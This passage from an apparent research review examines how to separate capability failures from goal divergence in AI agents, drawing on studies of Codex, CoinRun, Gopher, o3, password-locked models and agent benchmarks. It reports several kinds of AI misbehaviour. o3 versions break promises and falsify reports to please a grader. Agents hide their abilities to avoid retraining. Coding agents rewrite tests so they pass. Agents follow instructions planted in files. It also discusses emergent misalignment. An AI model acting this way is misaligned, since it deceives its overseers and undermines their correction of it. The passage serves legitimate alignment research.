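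Zhu and colleagues prove that even an observer who has the agent's full planner and world model cannot always tell how much of a loss each caused. For any loss $c$ within the range of the rewards, they construct a family of worlds in which the planner is responsible for $\lambda$ of the loss and the world model for $c-\lambda$, with $\lambda$ anywhere from 0 to $c$. The agent's record is the same in all of these worlds, however long the agent runs, and its world model may even be exactly right about every situation it meets. The worlds differ in what would have followed from actions the agent never takes, so the observer lacks information about the world rather than about the agent's mind.

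Progress on the positive results mostly means making them usable. Richens and Everitt's method assumes exact knowledge of the agent's policies, but a real observer sees only a limited number of choices. Levine lists as an open problem how many choices the observer would need, even when the utility function is already known.

A principal can still predict some of an agent's behaviour without knowing whether its beliefs or its goal are wrong. Rawat and Rust report that some predictions about behaviour under new conditions are the same for every combination of rewards and beliefs that fits the data. The café owner, for instance, can be confident that her agent will stop renting the stall if the price goes above $150, whether it has the wrong odds or the wrong values. But she can't predict from its past rentals what it would do with a better forecast. To find out, she would have to change its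 beliefs and watch what it does.

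## Experiments that establish ability before they infer a wrong goal

A principal who can change her agent can get more evidence than one who can only watch it. Suppose the purchasing agent keeps buying from C until she adds an instruction to get the best value for money, and then it immediately switches to A. It must have been able to find A, so an inability to rank suppliers can't explain the earlier orders. In many experiments, researchers likewise first show that a system could have done better, then attribute the failure to its goal.

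The design also suggests a rough way to divide a value loss. If $\pi_e$ is the agent's policy after the prompting or training that brings out its ability (researchers call this *elicitation*), then

$$L=\big[V(\pi^{*})-V(\pi_e)\big]+\big[V(\pi_e)-V(\pi)\big]$$

The first bracket is the principal's remaining loss when the agent performs as well as anyone can get it to. The design counts this loss as capability shortfall and the second bracket as goal divergence. If the new instruction had brought the agent only to B, each bracket would be 30. But elicitation may miss some of what the agent can do, making the second bracket too small, or teach the agent something new, making that bracket too large.

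### Codex and the buggy prompts

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) is an early example of this design. The researchers applied it to Codex, a family of OpenAI language models with up to 12 billion parameters, trained further on public code from GitHub. The largest model solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems on its first attempt, and the researchers wanted to know whether inability explained all of its failures.

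"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" informally calls a system misaligned if it is "capable" of a task people want done but "chooses" not to do it, and incompetent if it can't do the task. The paper then replaces this informal definition with conditions that an experiment can check. A model counts as capable of a task if researchers can get it to do the task by prompting, by fine-tuning on far less data than the original training used, or by altering its internals, as long as the technique draws on an ability the model already has. It also counts as capable if it can do a second task that requires the first.

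A model is *intent misaligned* if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, even though it is capable of outputting A and of distinguishing situations in which the user wants A from those in which the user wants B. These conditions are only sufficient, so a model that doesn't meet them may still be misaligned.

Chen and colleagues gave Codex prompts containing examples of code. Some examples were sound, and others had subtle bugs, such as counting one step too far or a single wrong character, so that the code often ran but gave the wrong answer. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the sound ones, and an instruction to write correct code helped a little but didn't close the gap. Even with no examples, the model did significantly worse than it could. The gap grew with model size, and the researchers expected it to persist, and perhaps widen, with more data and longer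 training.

Codex wrote better code after good examples, which established that it had the ability. The researchers didn't test the other condition, that Codex could tell what the user wanted. They assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach it to detect an instruction to write correct code. Their conclusion that Codex was misaligned depends on this assumption, which seems safe.

The researchers worried more about another explanation. Buggy examples might be so unlike the training data that the model could not write good code after seeing them. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because GitHub is full of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bugs. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on what the training data probably contained rather than on a further test.

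The trend with model size is weaker evidence than it looks. The gap between accuracy after good examples and accuracy after buggy ones would widen if larger models were better at continuing code in the style they find, but it would also widen if buggy examples reduced every model's accuracy by the same proportion. For example, if buggy examples halved the share of correct programs, the gap would be 5 percentage points for a model that gets 10% right after good examples and 20 points for one that gets 40% right.

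The conditions also don't identify Codex's goal. Chen and colleagues thought Codex was better described as trying to continue the prompt than as trying to help. They therefore predicted that it would follow insecure code with insecure code, and biased code with biased code, no matter how well it could write code.

### An agent that runs past the coin

Two other papers tried to identify the wrong goal a system had learned. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Its best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of points, worth 10. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, against a wall.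 The agent practised on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps.

The researchers then moved the coin to random places within the agent's reach. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. They called this *goal misgeneralisation*, a failure in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one that training rewarded. Mikulik had warned about this kind of failure, and the experiment showed it in a trained network. The researchers separately counted levels in which the agent died or got stuck as failures of capability. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents go for it much more often.

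Either "move right" or "go to the wall" could explain the original agent's behaviour, so the researchers built levels with a wall the agent could pass through. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. The agent's network also has a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come and is used in training to improve the part that chooses actions. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the coin had no detectable effect on them. Someone who inferred the agent's objective from these estimates would have wrongly expected it to stop there.

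But the agent may have wanted the coin all along and failed to recognise it anywhere except at the end of a level. Langosco and colleagues say that such an agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new position. It would then have the right goal but wrong beliefs, so missing the coin would be a failure of ability. The agent's skill with obstacles doesn't show which explanation is correct, because it needs that skill under both.

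Another of their experiments has the same ambiguity. An agent earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It may have come to value keys for their own sake, or it may still have expected them to run out.

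*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how capability failures and goal failures mix in agents that first propose a target and then plan how to reach it. Correcting an agent's false beliefs about which targets it can reach reduces capability failures, because understanding whether and how it can reach a target is itself an ability. It also reduces goal failures, because the agent picks fewer bad targets.

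### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues also gave a formal test for whether a failing system is pursuing a goal. It compares two kinds of explanation for a path $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions. An "agent" explanation says that the path came from something pursuing a reward function $R$. A "device" explanation says that it came from a fixed rule $d$ for reacting to observations, with no goal behind it. The total support for each kind is

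$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\mathrm{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\mathrm{dev}}(d)$$

where $\eta$ is how plausible each reward function or rule was before anyone saw the path. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new conditions and $p_{\mathrm{agt}}$ is greater than $p_{\mathrm{dev}}$ on average.

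They checked the definition on paths they constructed themselves in a 20-by-20 grid. In the table, a smaller $-\log p$ means a better explanation.

| Path | $-\log p_{\mathrm{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\mathrm{dev}}$ | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, path reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, path leads to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, path mostly wanders at random | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
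| Goal and start both moved, path reaches the goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test classifies the wandering agent as a capability failure, but it can do so only because the researchers decided in advance what counts as an agent. Every candidate goal was "reach this square", and every candidate agent took the best step except for random errors. This assumes noisy rationality again, so the test doesn't cover an agent with a consistent planning fault that leads it to the wrong square. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over goals is hard to define, that the calculations quickly become impossible in larger environments, and that the method doesn't suit systems of several agents well.

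### Capable if quickly tuned

Unlike the agent-and-device definition, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires that the system could have achieved the intended goal in the new conditions. Building on the Codex paper, it calls a model *capable* of a task in a given setting if the model can be tuned to do the task well there more quickly than it could learn the task from scratch. The tuning might be a better prompt or fine-tuning on a little data. A goal is consistent with the model's behaviour if the model does the corresponding task well without any tuning.

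Goal misgeneralisation requires that, in the new setting, the model is able to achieve the intended goal but its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other goal. The model doesn't need to represent the other goal internally or "desire" anything.

In one experiment, researchers prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to evaluate expressions such as $j+o-6$ in a dialogue with a user. The prompt told it to give the answer once it knew the value of every variable. It also included ten examples, each with exactly two unknowns, in which the computer asked for both values before answering. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but it still asked a question when there were none. Given $6+2$, it asked "What's 6?", and when the user told it that 6 is 6, it answered 8.

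Shah, Varma and colleagues describe the goal Gopher learned as asking the user at least one question before answering. The final answer shows that Gopher could do the sum. It is less clear that Gopher recognized the question as unnecessary, since a model that mistook the first number for an unknown would produce the same question.

Another of their examples shows both kinds of failure in one agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, and during training it learned to follow a partner that did know. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, a failure of capability. When they swapped in a partner that always visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully and did far worse than random movement would have, although it could see its own reward falling. Without this difference in skill, the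 size of the loss would not have revealed the cause.

In CoinRun, an agent meets the capability requirement if a little extra training would get it to collect coins anywhere. The 2% result doesn't quite test this, because those agents saw randomly placed coins from the start. *CoinRun* (2023) comes closer. Its agent kept learning in the levels with moved coins, without reward information there, and learned to go for the coin.

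### Later work on what agents learn to want

Shah, Varma and colleagues designed many of their examples to show the failure, so the examples don't indicate how common it is. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that many known cases depend on very simple systems and that none is close to catastrophic. It adds that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake. The objections about simplicity and severity are fair, but explaining the mistake shows only that a model has the ability, and these experiments exist because systems sometimes don't use an ability they have.

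Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the question more systematically, though still in small mazes. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, then trained most of them again, usually on a different object. They tested each agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, with 100 trials per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

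The training did not require the agents to have consistent preferences between objects they had never seen together. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, and tested them on the rest. In 89.73% of cases, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. This is better evidence of a goal than one striking failure, because the scores predicted choices that weren't used to fit them. It still doesn't show whether an agent wanted an object or mistook it for another, since consistent confusions would also give consistent scores.

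The agents usually followed shape more than colour, but an agent in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes favoured colour. It had learned to reach a yellow line, and it chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. So a developer can't tell from the reward alone which feature an agent will follow. Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first round of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked.

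*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines an agent as misgeneralising its goal if, in the new conditions, it is robustly capable of pursuing a goal other than the intended one, so the failure isn't merely one of ability. It also proves that whenever a training environment is ambiguous between two goals, training may produce an agent with the wrong one.

### Teaching a model that its grader and its developer disagree

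The experiments so far change the agent's surroundings but leave open what it believes about them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead change the model's beliefs to find out whom it serves when its *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs, rewards something its users or developers don't want. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and an aligned one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

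Stating in the prompt that the user and the grader want different things sometimes exposes the difference. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model answered 4. But a capable model may disbelieve such text or recognise it as a test, and some models did what the user asked because they reasoned that the real graders would reward that.

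Højmark and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts, which describe what each party prefers but never show an AI acting on it. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers feature $f$ and that the developer, $D$, prefers its opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is how often a copy's output has the feature, the measure is

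$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

A positive gap means the model follows the grader, $G$. The main comparisons use log-odds instead of rates, so that features that are initially very common or very rare can still show an effect.

The first features were programming style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Any model that can program can produce either, so a model that ignores its developer's preference hasn't failed for lack of skill. The two copies also start as the same network and train on matched documents, so their abilities should be about equal. If they behave differently, the likely reason is how the model uses its beliefs about who wants what. In the notation of the counterfactual swap, the researchers hold $P$ and $u$ roughly fixed, change $m$ in a known way, and learn about $u$ from the response.

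The two opposed preferences are essential. In preliminary tests the researchers taught models about one party at a time, and the results were much the same whichever party they chose. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that a fictional European law favored one style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. A model trying to please its users could similarly adopt the grader's preference because it assumed the users shared it.

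### Results from o3

The researchers applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different points in one run of reinforcement learning without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or the fictional law. When neither party was the grader, the gaps between the two changed little. The shift toward the grader was clear on short programming problems but mixed on some longer tasks.

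They then replaced style with honesty. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to complete its task. The table shows how often the earliest and latest versions broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
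| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that served the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. The late version was able to keep its promise, since it nearly always did when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. In a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports, the gap was again small for the early version and large for the late version.

The comparison within a row is stronger than the comparison between rows, because ability is roughly constant within a row. Between rows, the late version is more capable than the early one and may absorb the documents better. A model that had favoured the grader from the start, and only became better at remembering what it had read, would also show a growing gap. The flat results for pairs without the grader don't exclude this, because a model with no preference between two parties will show no gap however well it remembers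 them. Højmark and colleagues separately examined better absorption, longer reasoning and several other explanations, and concluded that none adequately accounts for the rise.

A model may also follow the grader because it has forgotten the developer's wishes. In one published example, the late version recalls that the grader likes single quotation marks and never mentions that the leadership prefers double ones. In another, it recalls that the leadership treats breaking a promise as a serious failure, reasons that the grader will run tests, and breaks the promise anyway. Only the second example clearly shows a wrong goal. The researchers chose both examples by hand, so we can't tell from them how often each happens.

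To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming problems, the method identified the right party every time. On three other tests, it worked for the grader and leadership versions, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader. They also tested a version of the same model that had learned to cheat on programming tests during training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

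The method has limits as a general test of goals. Researchers compare only the parties they name, so some other influence could matter more than any of them. If they find no gap, the model may not be reward-seeking, or it may not have absorbed the documents. The method also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim. The rise during training comes from a single run.

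### Revealing an ability or teaching it

The Codex conditions exclude techniques that add an ability, but it is hard to tell when a technique has done so. Knowing the kind of training isn't enough. According to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), good demonstrations can pass on behaviour that a model would never have produced on its own, while reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only make existing behaviour more frequent. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) formally defines the difference between teaching an ability and eliciting it.

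Researchers can study the problem by hiding an ability on purpose. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to use certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. When they then fine-tuned the models without the password, a few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to restore a hidden ability completely. Training on one hidden ability could also restore others, including some locked with different passwords.

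So hidden abilities tend to surface quickly. The Codex conditions depend on the converse, that an ability which surfaces quickly was already there, but the converse doesn't follow. A Spanish speaker learns Portuguese much faster than someone starting from nothing, even though she couldn't speak it before. If capability is defined by quick tuning, a model in her position might count as capable of Portuguese. A useful control would give the same few demonstrations to a model known to lack the ability. If it improved as much as the locked model, the locked model's improvement would not be evidence of a hidden ability.

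Researchers can avoid the difficulty by leaving the agent unchanged and testing it on each step of a task separately. Some scores of goal-directedness are based on such tests. But an agent that can do each step may still be unable to combine them. Similarly, an ability shown in an easier or more familiar setting may not carry over to the one where the agent failed, which is why Shah, Varma and colleagues tie capability to the setting of the failure.

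### Agents that hide what they can do

The design fails at its first step if the agent deliberately underperforms. Suppose the purchasing agent wants to keep buying from C and expects its principal to retrain it if she discovers that it can rank suppliers, so it fails every ranking test. Elicitation then changes nothing, and $\pi_e$ is the same as $\pi$. The second bracket is therefore zero, and the principal attributes the whole loss of 60 to capability shortfall, although all of it comes from goal divergence.

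The results from password-locked models are reassuring for tasks that people do well, because a few demonstrations can bring out the hidden ability. But Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of anyone who could demonstrate it. The researchers also trained these models to hide their abilities, and a model with its own reasons for hiding might respond differently to fine-tuning. People disagree about whether real models have deliberately underperformed in particular cases.

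The contrastive method is less vulnerable to this problem when it uses neutral features, because a model's choice of quotation marks, for example, reveals nothing about its skill. However, Højmark and colleagues expect that more capable models might notice an implanted belief and suppress the behaviour that would reveal their preferences.

### When the training target is to blame

Some failures that look like incompetence may come from training that rewarded the wrong thing. The blog post *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* gives the example of chatbots that make up facts. Training rewards confident guesses, because they are sometimes right, but doesn't reward "I don't know". The post gives the same explanation for flattery and for coding agents that rewrite a test so that it passes.

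These diagnoses need to meet both Codex conditions. The first is easy to meet, because any chatbot can produce the words "I don't know". The second requires that the model can tell when it doesn't know. The post argues that it often can, based on patterns inside the networks. When it can't, the invented fact is a capability shortfall, even though better rewards might have prevented it. The post also allows that a coding agent may be sincerely trying to help but not understand that the user wants to keep a file. That agent is aligned by Christiano's definition.

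A reader of the post objected that by this standard any departure from ideal behaviour is misalignment, including ordinary buggy software. The objection has some force if a system counts as capable whenever quick tuning would fix it, because a program with one wrong character needs only a tiny repair and so might count as capable of the right answer. The second Codex condition excludes such a program because it can't distinguish what its user wants from what they don't want.

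Even when a system clearly has the ability, an experiment may not show how it acquired the wrong goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on people's judgments to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. It may have learned from innocent questions to always be informative, and carried this over to harmful ones. But OpenAI had told the people judging its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this. One of the model's developers guessed that the judgments on such questions were inconsistent, and Shah, Varma and colleagues did not settle which explanation was right. OpenAI needed to change the judges' instructions if they had rewarded such answers, and to train the model on more questions of this kind if they hadn't.

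## Scoring agents against their own measured ability

Instead of prompting or training an agent to bring out its ability, researchers can test it unchanged on the separate steps of a task and calculate how well it should do on the whole. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, scored eight language models this way. They define goal-directedness as an agent's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they measure it with

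$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{E[R_{\pi}]-E[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c\in\Pi_c}E[R_{\pi_c}]-E[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

Here $R$ is how well the task turns out, $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\pi_0$ chooses actions at random, and $\Pi_c$ contains every policy with the agent's level of skill at the steps involved. An agent that makes full use of its skills scores 1, even if it does the task badly because those skills are poor. An agent that does only as well as chance scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated the agent's ability.

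Suppose an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks, whose heights are random between 5 and 10 cm. Towers of two randomly picked blocks average 15.0 cm, and towers of the tallest two average 17.5 cm. The agent's towers average 16.0 cm, but it measures blocks well enough to average 17.0 cm. Its score is (16.0 − 15.0)/(17.0 − 15.0) = 0.5. Its towers average 1.5 cm below the best possible, with 0.5 cm due to weak ability and 1.0 cm due to ability it didn't use. The elicitation-based split works the same way, but uses a prompted or retrained policy instead of a predicted one.

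The score doesn't show how large the loss is. Suppose a second agent measures so badly that it could reach only 15.2 cm with full effort, and it actually reaches 15.1 cm. It also scores 0.5, but it loses 2.4 cm, almost all from weak ability. Its score is also more sensitive to errors in the prediction. If each agent's prediction were 0.1 cm too high, the second agent's correct score would be 1, while the first agent's would rise only to 0.53.

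### Predicting full ability from the steps

Everitt and colleagues ran their tests in Blocksworld, a simulated table of blocks that a model controls by typing commands. Each measurement of a block has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The instructions state that measurements are noisy and that the model can take any number of them. For an 8 cm block, one measurement is typically off by about 0.8 cm, and the average of 16 measurements by about 0.2 cm.

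To predict how tall a tower the model could build, the researchers first asked it only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors over many trials. They then simulated a builder with the same measuring skill. The simulation took the true block heights from a real trial, added one of the recorded errors to each, picked the two blocks with the tallest estimates, and recorded their true combined height. The average over 10,000 repetitions was the height the model was predicted to reach if it used its full ability. If a model takes 16 readings when it is asked only to measure, but one when it is asked to build a tower, its towers will therefore be shorter than predicted.

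| Task | What the model must do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | From known heights, divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible | Listing arrangements, evaluating them, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite random changes to some actions and irrelevant Wikipedia extracts | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
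| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights | All five |

Three of the eight models came from Google DeepMind, three from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and newer models have since replaced them. In March and April 2025, each model attempted every task and subtask 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most fell clearly short of a score of 1 on information gathering and on the combined task, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that Everitt and colleagues could not be sure they fell short. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one combined trial, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several readings of each, and then built a poor tower without taking them.

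Goal-directedness diverged from performance on the plan-and-execute task. No model did the task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on goal-directedness because they built towers as accurately within the larger task as they did when building was all they had to do. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built almost perfectly in isolation but did no better than the others on the whole task, which lowered their goal-directedness scores.

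The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Most also kept their rank on a test of persistence, in which a tower of up to 15 blocks collapses and the model can rebuild it or give up. This suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about a model, at least on tasks involving blocks.

### A different goal, or trouble combining skills

The simulated builder never loses its notes and always picks the blocks that look tallest. A real agent might measure every block well and then mix up the measurements, and the score would count this planning error as unused ability. Everitt and colleagues read the logs to check for this and found that the models nearly always had the right approach. But on the three tasks with two towers, they had to add a nudge before the models reliably understood that their first arrangement might not be the best one.

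They also checked whether the models did worse because the conversations were long. They led the three Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation, so the models had at least as much text to handle as in the full task. The models generally did better than when they tackled the full task unaided, though Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some conditions. Conversation length therefore can't fully explain the weaker results on the full task. But someone who leads an agent through each step is also doing its planning, which would help both an agent that can't maintain a plan and one that doesn't bother to.

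The effect of encouragement is somewhat better evidence. In the information-gathering task, Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when the prompt told it to "really go for it" and shorter ones when the prompt said that its answer didn't matter. If the model had already been using all the ability it could bring to the task, encouragement should have made no difference. Even with encouragement, it fell far short of its predicted performance. The remaining gap could come from trouble combining skills, or from a preference that a few words of encouragement don't override.

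Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained their models to prefer short answers and finishing promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block sixteen times. If a model values brevity for its own sake, the unused 1.0 cm is goal divergence. If it takes fewer measurements because it thinks the user is in a hurry, the 1.0 cm comes from a false belief about the user.

The unused part of an agent's measured ability can overstate goal divergence, since it includes any trouble combining skills, but it can also understate the divergence. Everitt and colleagues assume that short subtasks need less goal-directedness than long tasks. An agent that cuts corners on the subtasks too will have a low predicted ability, so it could score 1 without trying hard at anything.

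### Instructions the user didn't give

An agent can also complete its task and do something extra that the user didn't ask for. Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *No More, No Less*, using the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They removed a necessary piece of information from each task's instruction and put it back as a *cue* in a file or message that the agent was likely to come across. Next to the cue they placed a *distractor*, a plausible instruction unrelated to the user's goal. In one task, the user wants records recovered from a damaged database. The cue is that one of the database's files needs repair, and the distractor is an instruction to save the operating system's kernel version in a new file.

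*Cue utilization*, $U$, is how often an agent solves the altered task after seeing the cue, counting only tasks it can solve from the full instruction. *Distraction resistance*, $R$, is how often the agent leaves a distractor alone after seeing it. Mavali and colleagues multiply the two to get a task-alignment score. They tested ten agents three times on each task, and the table shows average results for five of them.

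| Agent | Original tasks solved | Cue utilization | Distraction resistance | Task alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 75% | 12% | 9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51% | 66% | 50% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 31% | 72% | 52% | 37% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were about equally good at the original tasks, so ability at those tasks can't explain why GPT-5.5 followed so many more distractors. In the database task, GPT-5.5 wrote that the job "also requires" saving the kernel version, which suggests it falsely believed the user wanted this. Claude Opus 4.7 decided to ignore the request because it hadn't come from the user. If GPT-5.5 did misjudge what the user wanted, it could still be aligned in Christiano's sense.

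A follow-up experiment fits the reading that agents try to work out what belongs to the job and are easily misled. MiniMax M2.7 resisted 88% of distractors unrelated to the task, 68% of those that matched only the surrounding files, and 50% of those that closely matched the task. An agent that valued obeying every instruction it found would have no reason to distinguish among them. Agents were also 9 to 19 percentage points more likely to follow a distractor when a useful cue was next to it.

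Weak ability can also look like good judgment. Agents followed between 52.5% and 72.8% of the distractors in program comments, data files and command output, but only 10.8% of those in images, videos and similar files. Mavali and colleagues suspect that the agents couldn't reliably read instructions in those formats. Cue utilization includes a check for ability, and distraction resistance would need one too.

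The check on cue utilization can also give a wrong result. An agent that solves a task only half the time may succeed by luck on the full instruction, and if it later fails by chance, that will look like a failure to use the cue.

The distractors were harmless by design, so the user lost almost nothing when an agent followed them. Low resistance predicts a loss only where the stray instructions do damage. Mavali and colleagues also tried six defences against malicious instructions, but these mostly suppressed useful information too. One cut the share of distractors that GPT-5.4 mini followed from 65% to 3%, but it also cut the share of tasks the model solved from 36% to 1%.

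### Finding out what a user wants

In ordinary use, the user often has the missing information. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) studies how well 14 models find it out by asking. (The lead author is Andy Dai, not the Wei Dai who argued with Christiano.) A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything relevant about its situation. Here, the hidden part is the task. A second language model plays a user who starts with a vague request, such as wanting something to keep a child busy, when the real target is a particular toy excavator. The assistant asks questions until it decides it knows enough to start work.

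After each exchange, the researchers asked the assistant, in a separate conversation, to rank 15 possible tasks by how likely each was to be the one the user wanted. The assistant's alignment score depended on where it ranked the correct task when it decided to start, from 1 for first place to 0 for last. When users began with the vaguest requests, the models ranked the correct task first 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in command-line jobs. Random guessing would rank it first about 7% of the time.

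Dai and colleagues compared these alignment scores with each model's ability to do similar tasks from a full description. In shopping, the models were almost equally able, scoring between 81.1% and 88.4%, but their alignment scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.81. Ability varied much more in the other two settings, where it explained 43% of the differences in alignment between models on GDPVal (the professional tasks) and 50% on Terminal-Bench. A component independent of ability explained another 39% in each case, though the evidence for it was weaker on GDPVal ($p=0.055$) than on Terminal-Bench ($p=0.017$).

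Asking good questions is an ability, so the 39% does not measure the effect of wrong goals, even though it is independent of how well a model does a task from a full description. In a small shopping study by Dai and colleagues that used somewhat more specific requests, people playing the assistant identified the right product 48% of the time and the best model 37%. When the researchers gave the models transcripts of the conversations that people had led, the median model improved from about 25% to 49.5%. The models could interpret good answers but were bad at getting users to give them. An agent that buys the wrong toy for this reason has a false belief about what its principal wants rather than a wrong goal.

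Some of the differences between models look more like habits. In every setting, the GPT-5.4 models averaged between one and 2.5 exchanges before starting work, while Qwen3.5-9B averaged between six and nine. Starting early could reflect a preference for short conversations or a mistaken belief that the task is already clear. False confidence seems to explain at least part of GPT-5.4 mini's early starts. In 48% of its professional-work conversations, it ranked the wrong task first, with certainty above the median for conversations in the study.

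### When training also lowers ability

Researchers who study how training changes a model's goals have a related problem, because training can also damage the model's abilities. In *emergent misalignment*, training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. In the original example, researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to give harmful advice in conversations unrelated to programming. But some answers that look ill-intentioned may instead occur because training made the model worse at answering.

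Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark that measures both changes. They trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They then tested each result for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and dangerous advice, using questions from outside the subject of the training data. If a model showed a behaviour at rate $r$ before training and $r'$ afterwards, its shift is

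$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

so a rise from 50% to 75% counts as 0.5, half of the distance to the worst possible rate. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models hardly shifted at all. The bad answers were therefore responsible, rather than the subject matter or the training procedure.

Domingues and colleagues tracked ability with tests of science knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. They flagged a result as potentially confounded when a model lost more than five percentage points on average while its behaviour got worse. Two models exceeded this threshold when averaged over the 13 datasets. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points and had the largest behavioural shift, 0.565. Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9 points and shifted by 0.217. Gemma-3-12B shifted by almost the same amount, 0.220, but its ability rose by 1.3 points. A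 model can therefore shift by about 0.22 without losing ability on these tests, although lost ability may still account for part of the shift in the two flagged models.

The risk of mistaking lost ability for changed aims depends on the behaviour. The benchmark detects invented facts by comparing a model's answer with a correct one, so a model that has forgotten the correct answer may look worse even if its aims haven't changed. Forgetting facts is a much less plausible reason for a model to start writing abuse. Ministral-3-14B shifted by 0.644 on abusive content, so lost knowledge probably isn't the only cause of its result, even with the flag.

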